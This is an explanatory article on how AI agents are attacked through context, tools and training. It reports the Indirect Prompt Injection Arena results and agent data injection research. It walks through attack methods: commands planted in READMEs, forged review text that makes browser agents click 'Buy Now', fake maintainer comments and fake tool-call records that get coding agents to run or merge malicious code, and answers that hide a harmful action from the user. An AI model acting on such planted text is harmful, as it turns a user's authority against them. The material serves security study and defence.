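# How AI systems are influenced through context, tool chains and training, and how to map these attack surfaces

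## What an AI agent acts on besides the user's request

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's text causes actions, such as searching the web, changing a file or sending an email. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working description of an agent as a system that pursues goals for a user with external tools. An agent's actions depend on the user's request, but also on text the user never sees, the software around the model, and the model's earlier training. Other people can change many of these inputs, and security engineers call the full set of such openings the attack surface.

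Consider an agent that maintains a public software project. It reads issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post, and it keeps notes from one session to the next. It uses its own tools and a tool server run by an outside company. Its model is open-weight, meaning the developer published the trained parameters for anyone to download, and someone has since fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples). The agent can run commands on a computer, open pull requests (proposed changes to the project's code) and send messages.

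### One turn of the loop

Suppose a maintainer of the project asks the agent to find out why the software fails to build on Windows, and to fix it. The harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, puts that request into a much longer text before the model receives it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the example agent would work in much the same way. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, comes near the start, along with the tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments. Codex then adds a message about file permissions, any instructions it has gathered from the user's side, the current working directory and, after these, the request. The example agent's harness would also insert the notes from earlier sessions. Everything the model receives for one step is called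 the context.

Given the context, the model produces either a final message or a tool call. Here it produces a call to fetch the issue about Windows. The harness, not the model, executes the call, appends the text of the issue to the context and runs the model again. The model then outputs a command to run the project's tests. The harness runs the command, appends the printed output to the context and runs the model again. Later tool calls edit a file and open a pull request. The turn ends when the model writes to the maintainer without calling another tool.

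Bolin points out that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Each new prompt normally begins with the previous one, unaltered, so the issue, which a stranger wrote, is still in the context if the model produces a command thirty steps later. But when the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote this shorter version itself, as a summary, so a stranger's claim could remain in the context in the agent's own words.

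### One stream of tokens

The harness stores these items separately, with labels, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a page from a course on agents, explains that software joins all the messages of a conversation into one prompt, and that the model does not "remember" the conversation. The only labels left in the sequence are role tags, which mark whether text came from the system, the user, the model or a tool.

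OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format describes the tags for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The table below lists the five roles in the order of priority that applies when instructions conflict. The right-hand column applies the format to the example agent.

| Role tag | What it marks | Who wrote the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| system | the model's identity, dates, reasoning effort, built-in tools | the agent's operator, from OpenAI's template |
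| developer | standing instructions and descriptions of added tools | the operator, but also the company behind the tool server |
| user | the request | the maintainer |
| assistant | reasoning, tool calls, answers | the model |
| tool | results of tool calls | anyone who posted an issue or published a page that the agent fetched |

In the developer row, an outside company's tool descriptions share the second-highest rank with the operator's own instructions, while results from the same company's tool rank lowest. Codex has a milder mismatch, since its harness puts the note about the working directory under the user role, though no user typed it. A role tag records where the harness put the text and is poor evidence of who wrote it.

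The tags also get their meaning only from training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two chat models that were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different tags, and warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the harness leaves out the tag that opens the model's own turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Training also teaches models, more or less reliably, to rank one role above another.

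In symbols, the model computes

P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ ; θ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the context and θ stands for the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced. The formula has no separate place for "who wrote this" or "this part is only data". Apart from the random draw that picks a token from the probabilities, whatever shifts the output of a step has to come in through the context or through the weights. And the weights are the same for every request. If fine-tuning has made the example agent's model quick to act on anything that looks like a build instruction, the maintainer inherits that tendency along with the download.

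### Who can write where, and when

Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can influence the agent through its *context*. For the example agent, that includes everyone who can post an issue or edit a web page that the agent looks up, at any time before the agent reads it. The agent's notes can make this influence last longer. If the agent copies a stranger's sentence into its notes in March, it will read the sentence again in June, perhaps after the original issue has disappeared. The Frontier Model Forum calls deliberate use of an agent's notes in this way "memory poisoning".

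Influence through *chained components* comes from the tools and services attached to the agent, and from one component's output becoming another's input. The company that runs a tool server, its software suppliers, and anyone who breaks into either can change these components. They can do so when the operator installs the tool, at each update, and sometimes during a session. Bolin mentions that servers using MCP, a common protocol for connecting tools to agents, can change their list of tools mid-session. He also notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Part of this influence reaches the model as text, so this category overlaps with context. But components also run code, so a compromised tool is, as the Frontier Model Forum puts it, both a malicious-code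 threat and a route for injected text.

Influence through *training* happens earliest. Much of the text used in pre-training comes from the public web, so anyone who publishes there can contribute to it, perhaps years before the agent exists. Fewer people can influence the fine-tuning data, and fewer still can alter the weights file that the operator downloads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, counts the weights as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must all be secure for the system to be secure. It also lists poisoning a saved model as a possible supply-chain attack. Training can also create weaknesses that nobody intended, because the model learns to rely on assumptions that nothing in the running system checks. One such assumption is that a tag roughly indicates who wrote the text. Influence through training persists across sessions,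 because starting a new session clears the context but doesn't change the weights.

### From a stranger's text to an action

A trust boundary is a place where data passes from a party with less authority to a component with more. The example agent has one at the issue tracker, where a stranger's text enters the context of a program that can run commands. Slides from a UT Austin course place the boundary for coding agents inside the model's context, where trusted instructions and untrusted data sit together. A boundary there is hard to enforce because no check can be placed between two parts of one token sequence once the model is processing them.

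OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes the terms "source" and "sink" from older security practice. A source is a place where an outsider can write, and a sink is an action or output with consequences. For the example agent, a public issue is a source and the tool that sends messages is a sink. An attacker needs both. In a scenario from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up, and the project's README file contains a line telling the AI to download and run a program. The attack depends on the line reaching the model and on a shell tool that executes whatever the model produces. Without the shell, the worst the README could cause is a bad answer.

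The shell in that scenario acts with the user's permissions, not those of the person who wrote the README. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone leads into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a party who lacks it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the name from what he called a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates source code. According to UT Austin's slides on the case, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had permission to write to a system file that held billing records. Ordinary users did not, but they could choose the name of the file in which the compiler would store debugging output. A user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. In the agent example, the equivalent is a stranger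 who cannot change the project's code but posts an issue that gets the agent to change it.

Hardy's compiler receives the file name in a known slot from a known person, so the system can check that name against the user's permissions instead of the compiler's. An agent lacks this remedy because the commands its model produces have no single, known source. The maintainer's request, the stranger's issue, the notes and the weights all contribute to a command, and nobody can tell from the output how much each contributed.

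### What SQL has and a language model lacks

Programmers have dealt with a similar-looking problem, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a web shop builds its search command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, a visitor can type SQL instead of a product name and change the command that the database runs. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database works out the command's structure from the part the programmer wrote, so it treats the visitor's text as a value even if that text is valid SQL.

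A language model has no such parser. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this his central argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing in December 2025 that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'". Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. They work because developers join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as though the two were firmly separated.

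Role tags only partly separate instructions from data. Each tag has its own token number, so a careful harness can encode an imitation tag in untrusted text as ordinary characters, which prevents the text's author from closing one message and opening another. To that extent, the structure is as strict as SQL's. But a database's parser also determines how text in a parameter slot is handled, whereas a model may still follow instructions in a correctly tagged tool result.

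David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". His argument is sound for the model alone, but it doesn't rule out strict code around the model, which he recommends. This includes a rule, which he credits to an exchange on X, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. OpenAI is more hopeful and expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human employee would. Yet it also built a check for ChatGPT that looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party, and then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. For now, a cautious engineer would build much the same safeguards under either view of how good models can become.

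### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the operator's instructions. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in content that the model reads while working, and may never interact with the agent. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it.

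In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment. Research at the time assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They argued that applications that retrieve text blur the line between data and instructions, so that processing a retrieved page comes to resemble running a stranger's program. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page open in the browser, and found that instructions invisible to the human reader still affected the model. They also described delivery by email, through imported code, through text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat, and through a small first injection that makes the model fetch a larger one. They listed several consequences, including injections that persist in a model's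 memory between sessions and injections that spread from mailbox to mailbox, and built first examples of both.

The researchers demonstrated their attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and applications they built with GPT-4. These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do. According to OpenAI, an early attack could be as simple as putting direct instructions in a Wikipedia article, but models have since become less vulnerable to this, and effective attacks have come to resemble social engineering. In 2025, outside researchers reported one that used a plausible office email about a restructuring, which assured the recipient's AI assistant that it had full authorization to submit an employee's details.

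Researchers measure how often an attack works by its success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. If 20 of 1,000 planted issues get the example agent to run the attacker's command, the rate is 2%. The rate means little unless the attacker and the task are specified. OpenAI says the restructuring email worked 50% of the time in testing, when the user had asked ChatGPT to go through the day's emails and read every source about a new employee process. That request leads ChatGPT straight to the planted email. The post doesn't give the number of trials or the rate for any other request, so the 50% doesn't measure the risk to a user who asks about something unrelated, such as the time of a lunch.

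A low success rate can understate the risk, because a public issue tracker lets the attacker try again. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who files a hundred issues would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent. A close copy of a text that failed will probably fail too, which lowers the probability, but an attacker who can see the failures will change the text and raise it.

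## Instructions hidden in retrieved content: the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A success rate needs a stated attacker and a stated task, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena supplied both on a large scale. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the first round of this public competition in late 2025, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reported the results in March. The Arena tested instruction injection, the kind of indirect prompt injection in which a model takes data for a command. (An attacker can also forge a fact, such as who wrote a message, without giving any command. That is a different attack.)

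### How the competition worked

The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 18 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping, finance or home automation. Another 15 put a coding agent in a software project, and in the other 8 an agent operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Every scenario began with a prewritten conversation in which a user asked for something harmless. Each scenario had a single injection point, such as a product review, a code comment or a web advert, where an outsider could plausibly write. The participant wrote the text for that point, and the agent then took one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

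In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a marketing email whose body the attacker controls. The attacker's text must get the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If this works, the user reads an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. The organisers picked harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work. An email assistant routinely marks emails as read, so the tool call alone wouldn't look suspicious.

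An attack normally had to meet two conditions. The agent had to carry out the harmful action, which a program checked by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target. The agent's final answer also had to conceal what had happened, which a language model scored on up to three criteria. In one scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and a successful attack makes it post a one-star review and tell the user that the five-star review is up. Seven scenarios checked only the action, and two only the answer. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer. Many products also show a log of tool calls, but the logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

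The concealment condition lowers the reported rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed the check in only 24% of such cases, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% rates are more relevant to a company that the action would harm whether or not the user noticed.

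### Every model failed some of the time

After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2%. An attempt here means any exchange with the agent, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. The successes make up 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Attempts succeeded least often against Opus 4.5 and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four belonged to a pilot), and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

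More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, attack success had only a weak negative correlation with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions (r = −0.31), and with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more than how capable they are, which fits the low rates across the Claude and GPT families. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which removes one source of bias.

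To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would therefore probably do better to develop the attack against the most resistant model available.

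The researchers also looked for attacks that worked in many scenarios with only small changes in wording. The most successful template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. One participant wrote all 63 versions. Such a template is worrying because someone with little skill could copy it, but once it is known, it is also the easiest kind of attack for a developer to train against.

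The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, most of which had similar success rates, between 3% and 4%. The most successful strategy, planting fake reasoning for the model to continue, worked 4.3% of the time. Emotional appeals were the least successful, at 1.6%. Several common strategies imitated role tags or invented messages from the user, which exploits how models identify who is speaking.

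### What a hundred attempts can do

For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with attempts. Participants didn't run out of working attacks, even against the strongest models, although most models faced many thousands of attempts. A defender can't assume that attackers will run out of ideas after the first few thousand failures.

At 0.5% per attempt, a hundred independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The Arena's attempts weren't independent, because participants reused whatever worked and some scenarios were much harder than others. All of Opus 4.5's failures fell in 13 of the 37 scenarios. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, the success rate within those 13 would have been about 1.4%, and a hundred independent attempts at one of them would succeed at least once with probability 76%. A hundred attempts at one of the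 other 24 would, on this evidence, all fail. An attacker facing a randomly chosen scenario would then have a 27% chance of success, while an attacker who could choose one of the 13 would have a 76% chance.

Gray Swan's benchmarks also measure repeated attempts directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on its tests of the model), published in July 2026, includes a benchmark drawn from the Arena's second round. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The fourth column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

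| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Number of attempts | Success if independent | Success as measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Arena benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Arena benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Arena benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

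In every row, repeated attempts helped the attacker less than they would have if the attempts were independent. Even so, a hundred attempts raised the attacker's chance of success against Opus 4.5 from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

### What the competition left out

Arena participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A stranger who posts an issue for an agent to find would have to guess the maintainer's request and the agent's tools. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. They didn't test attacks that build up over several turns, where the attacker could respond to the agent's actions.

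Other design choices also affect the results. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models, and they disabled extended reasoning for 10 of the 13 models. In the reruns, reasoning seemed to help Kimi K2 resist attacks slightly, with 30% succeeding when it was on and 35% when it was off. The competition also ran each attack only once per model, although in the reruns, successful attacks often failed the second time.

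"Upper bound" is too strong if it means that nobody could do better. OpenAI later built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the Arena. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The human figure looks low, though, because the Arena's curated set contains 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine per scenario. Participants must therefore have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. OpenAI presumably counted differently, and GPT-Red's real advantage may be smaller than the two percentages suggest. Even so, 84% is far above what participants are known to have achieved against most of the stronger models, so those models probably seemed robust partly because human effort was limited.

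### Training the model and screening the text

One of the two usual defenses against instruction injection is hardening, which means training the model itself to resist. Meta's SecAlign-70B, one of the models in the Arena, learned from pairs of answers to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows the planted instruction. Even so, the curated set includes 217 of the participants' successful attacks on it, about five times as many as on Opus 4.5.

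The other defence is a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic uses classifiers it calls probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products, an "auto mode" adds a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The second classifier can catch a harmful action even if the text that caused it looked innocent. The Arena's email scenario would be hard for it to catch, though, because marking an email as read is rarely dangerous.

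Both defences tend to look best against attacks that their designers already knew about. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) took twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules) and adapted their attacks to each one, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who studies it. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for competitions on similar grounds, because real adversaries keep adjusting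 to their targets and evaluations have to do the same.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both fixed and adaptive tests. In the fixed test, Reflection planted a single message, which posed as the user, in tool results and tried it on 11 models. On the first of its two test suites, the success rate ranged from 0% to 43.4%. Reflection then added a short policy to the standing instructions, telling the model to treat tool results as data, and the rate for the most vulnerable model fell from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection warns that this result measures resistance to only one attack, which never adapts. Gray Swan also attacked Reflection's own model, Beam, with an automated attacker called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts rarely worked, but Shade still found a working attack in most scenarios. Beam's results looked very different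 in the two tests, but the tests used different software around the model, so they don't isolate the effect of adaptation.

### Newer models and later rounds

Gray Swan has kept running the competition, with rounds in early 2026, April, June, July and August. The benchmark in Anthropic's Opus 5 card replays 1,130 attacks from the early 2026 round, which had 28 new scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

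These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.5% that Opus 4.5 got in the first round, because the scenarios are different, the models used extended reasoning, and Anthropic selected attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, although the known difference in treatment favours its rivals. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards, but tested other developers' models through their public services, some of which may have had safeguards.

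TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's own test results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. Direct attacks generated by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, averaging 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. This reverses the order in Anthropic's results, where Sol was the most robust of the three and Luna the least, so the models' ranking depends on which attacks the tester uses.

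Attack success rates also depend on the setting, as VentureBeat noted of the figures for Claude Opus 4.8. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 7.03% of the time in coding tests and 31.5% in browser tests. Anthropic's later card gives the following rates for the same two settings, again with extended reasoning. The safeguard was the probes in the coding tests and auto mode in the browser tests.

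| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% |

Guardrails have improved. In Anthropic's earlier test of Claude's browser extension, the old safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while a newer set lowered it to 1.4%. The browser results in the table suggest that guardrails now provide most of a weaker model's protection, since Opus 4.8 with auto mode was far safer than Opus 5 without it.

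The 0% in the last row doesn't rule out successful attacks, though it led to The Decoder's hopeful headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.2%. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, 129 is the more relevant count, and up to 2.3% of scenarios could be vulnerable. The result also covers only the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker would design new ones to get around auto mode.

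The coding figures have a related problem because Anthropic's automated attacker, again Shade, used what it had learned from attacking earlier models to attack the new ones. Some of the drop from 7.03% to 0.56% may come from attacks that fitted the older models better. Given what Nasr and colleagues found, an attacker that learned from attacking Opus 5 itself would probably do better, though these numbers can't show by how much.

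Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reasonably concludes from the Arena benchmark that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The claim about specific cases has good support. The claim of impossibility goes further than David C, who wrote only that a complete fix may never come, and one reader objected in the comments that models with a different architecture might avoid the problem.

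### From test results to harm

These rates measure how often injections succeed in tests, not how often they hurt people. TechRepublic makes a similar point about OpenAI's percentages, which don't give the probability of a breach in a real product. Outside the tests, a web page with hidden instructions for AI agents shows that somebody tried an attack. To show harm, an investigator would also need evidence that an agent read the page and acted on it, and that the action caused damage.

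Demonstrations on released products fall in between. Dziemian and colleagues cite several by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, whose targets included Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. These are good evidence that products people use have been open to attack, but they don't show whether criminals used the same openings, or how often.

A lack of reported victims would be only mildly reassuring, because concealed attacks can go unnoticed. People will notice an emptied bank account, but a user whose assistant left an email out of a summary may never connect the missed deadline with a marketing message, and so has nothing to report.

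Low attack success rates can also add up when an attacker doesn't care who the victim is. Anthropic notes that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. If 10,000 agents read such a page and each had a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about 20 would do so on average. That average holds whether or not the agents' failures are independent. But if the agents all run the same model, their failures may well be correlated, so that most such pages would compromise no agents and an occasional one would compromise a great many at once.

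## Forged facts in trusted fields: agent data injection

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, which Choi, Kim and colleagues posted in July 2026, describes an attack that forges a fact the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment. The agent then does what its user asked on the basis of the forgery. The researchers, most of them at Seoul National University, call this agent data injection. It needs no command from the attacker, whereas a participant in the Arena had to get a model to act on a stranger's command to win.

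### Trusted and untrusted data

An email tool returns each message as a record with labelled fields, such as an identifier, a sender, a subject and a body. The email service supplies the identifier and the sender, but whoever wrote the email can put anything in the subject and the body. Choi and colleagues define trusted data as data that the tool or the agent generates by its own internal logic. This includes the identifier, the sender, the names of the fields and the record of which tools the agent has called. Untrusted data is anything an attacker can control, directly or indirectly. Most of it is outside text that a tool passes on with little or no change, such as an email body or a product review.

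One tool result usually contains both kinds, and the role tags don't help to tell them apart, because the whole result sits under a single "tool" tag. The tool itself need not be malicious. A month before the paper appeared, Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, reported a similar warning from Google's Chrome team that a trusted tool may return text from third parties, such as reviews.

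The attacker in the paper can only post reviews or comments and send emails. The agent, its tools and the websites all work as intended. Agent data injection requires the model to treat the attacker's text as something the tool supplied, so an ordinary lie doesn't count. If a job applicant hides invented experience in a CV and a screening model accepts it, the model has still treated it as part of the CV.

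### Why the agent still does the user's task

The paper expresses the difference from instruction injection in two formulas. Let I stand for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that the second text is embedded in the first. An instruction injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ A, (T, U))

In words, the attacker's text sits in untrusted data, but the model's output is almost the same as if the text were part of the instructions. An agent data injection succeeds when

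LLM(I, (T, U ‖ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ‖ A, U))

Here the output is almost the same as if the attacker's text were part of the trusted data.

The two formulas have the same left-hand side because the attacker writes in the same place in both cases. In the second formula, the instructions I are the same on both sides, so the agent keeps working on the user's task. If a developer asks for the maintainer's fix, the agent looks for a comment by a maintainer, finds what appears to be one and applies the fix. A defence that checks for signs of the agent obeying somebody else will not detect this attack.

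The brackets and commas in the formulas are the researchers' notation. The model must infer from punctuation and layout alone where trusted data ends and untrusted data begins.

### How a model reads separators

Many tools return their results in JSON, a format that puts each record in braces and each piece of text in quotation marks. If an email body contains a quotation mark, the tool escapes it by putting a backslash in front. A parser, the program that normally reads JSON, always treats an escaped quotation mark as part of the text, not the end of it. So if an attacker types a fake email record into the body of a real email, the parser still reads one email, with the fake record as part of its body.

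A language model doesn't apply this rule. It computes its output from the whole context, so a passage that looks like a second email can affect the output much as a real one would. Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection (a delimiter is a separator). In SQL injection, the attacker's characters must match the database's syntax exactly, so escaping them is enough to stop the attack. Here, the model can still treat the passage as a second email even though the tool escapes everything correctly and the JSON is valid.

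To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave six models a tool result and a simple question about it, such as who wrote the first comment. The results imitated or came from calendars, cloud drives, emails, GitHub pages, paper reviews and web pages. An attack counted as successful if the model answered with the attacker's data.

| Model | JSON | Web page data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
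| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Opus 4.5, which was the hardest model to attack in the Arena's first round, gave the forged answer about a third of the time. The tests aren't equivalent, since a wrong answer is much less serious than a concealed harmful action. The JSON rates are too close together to rank the models. They are all consistent with a total of 67 attacks per model. If that was the total, 21 attacks succeeded against the best model and 29 against the worst. Four of the six models did much worse on web page data than on JSON, probably because web agents don't escape separators at all, so an attacker can type the real ones.

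The researchers then tried progressively less accurate imitations on GPT-5.2. In JSON, the success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% whether the forgery used escaped quotation marks, curly ones or dollar signs. On web page data, using the wrong kind of bracket lowered the rate from 100% to between 20.0% and 53.3%. When the JSON forgery was a set of loose fields instead of a whole record, the rates for the six models fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%. The models seem to respond more to the overall shape of a record than to any particular character, so filtering out a short list of dangerous characters is unlikely to stop these attacks.

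### Three attacks on released products

The first demonstration made web agents click the wrong button. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis of Anthropic's browser extension, most browser agents work from a simplified version of the page in which every button and text box has an identifier. The agent's software keeps a private map from each identifier to the real element. Choi and colleagues attacked three such agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered the elements in order, so an attacker could predict a button's number.

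In the attack, a user asks the agent to summarise the reviews on a shopping page. One review contains text that looks like the entry for a "Read More" button but has the number of the real "Buy Now" button. To read the rest of the reviews, the model outputs a click on that number. The software looks the number up in its map and clicks "Buy Now", so the attack works without changing the shop's buttons or the agent's map.

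In the second demonstration, agents credited a stranger's comment to a maintainer. The same attack could be used against the example agent that looks after a public software project. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a maintainer suggested in an issue. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI generally refuse to run commands posted by unknown users when given this request. So the attacker posts a comment whose body contains what looks like another comment, with a maintainer's name and role, recommending a command. The agents attributed the command to the maintainer and ran it on the developer's machine. The attack exploited the developer's precaution of asking only for the maintainer's fix.

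The third demonstration forged a step in the agent's own work. The attacker opens a pull request with malicious code and includes a fake tool call and result in the description, so that the agent appears to have already fetched the code changes and the changes appear harmless. When a developer asks for a review, the agent assesses the harmless changes in the description and merges the malicious ones, which it never fetched. This worked on the same three coding agents. A harness can encode imitation role tags as ordinary characters, but that offers limited protection if a model accepts inexact separators, and none if the separator is only a line break, as the researchers found in Codex.

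The last attack is the most flexible, because a forged tool result can contain anything, including the outcome of a security check. The researchers also got ChatGPT and Claude to name the wrong sender of an email and got Claude Code to attribute a Slack message with sensitive content to the channel's administrator.

All of these attacks require knowing how the agent lays out its data. This is easy to learn for GitHub comments because the coding agents display the tool's output. The researchers read Nanobrowser's layout in its public source code and reverse-engineered those of the other browser agents. The record of tool calls was harder to get because the vendors' servers assemble it, so the researchers had to jailbreak the models to reveal its format. Choi told The Hacker News, a security news site, that jailbreaking took varying effort but worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini. He added that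 a company's large and small models tend to share a format, so an attacker can get it from the small one, which is easier to jailbreak. Keeping the format secret slows attackers down but isn't a reliable defense.

### Why confirmation prompts did not help

Claude in Chrome asked the user for permission before clicking, and the three coding agents asked by default before running a command. The attacks still worked because the permission prompts left out what the user needed to know or repeated the forged data.

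Claude in Chrome's approval prompt named the website but not the button, so a click on "Buy Now" looked the same as a click on "Read More". Claude Code's prompt for the planted command included an explanation, but the model had misread the comment and described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. The prompt for the merge gave the pull request's number but didn't identify the code the agent had reviewed. A developer could open the pull request and read the code, but that would defeat the purpose of asking an agent to review it. Choi and colleagues conclude from the wording of the prompts that users would probably approve these actions. They didn't test this with users, but the prompts seem to have given users little reason to refuse.

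In all three attacks, the software around the model had access to the correct information. The browser agent's map led to the real button, GitHub's response contained the real author, and the harness had a record of which tools it had run. A confirmation prompt built from those records could have shown the user "Buy Now", or the name of the stranger who posted the comment. The demonstrations are therefore stronger evidence against prompts that rely on the model's account of events than against confirmation in general.

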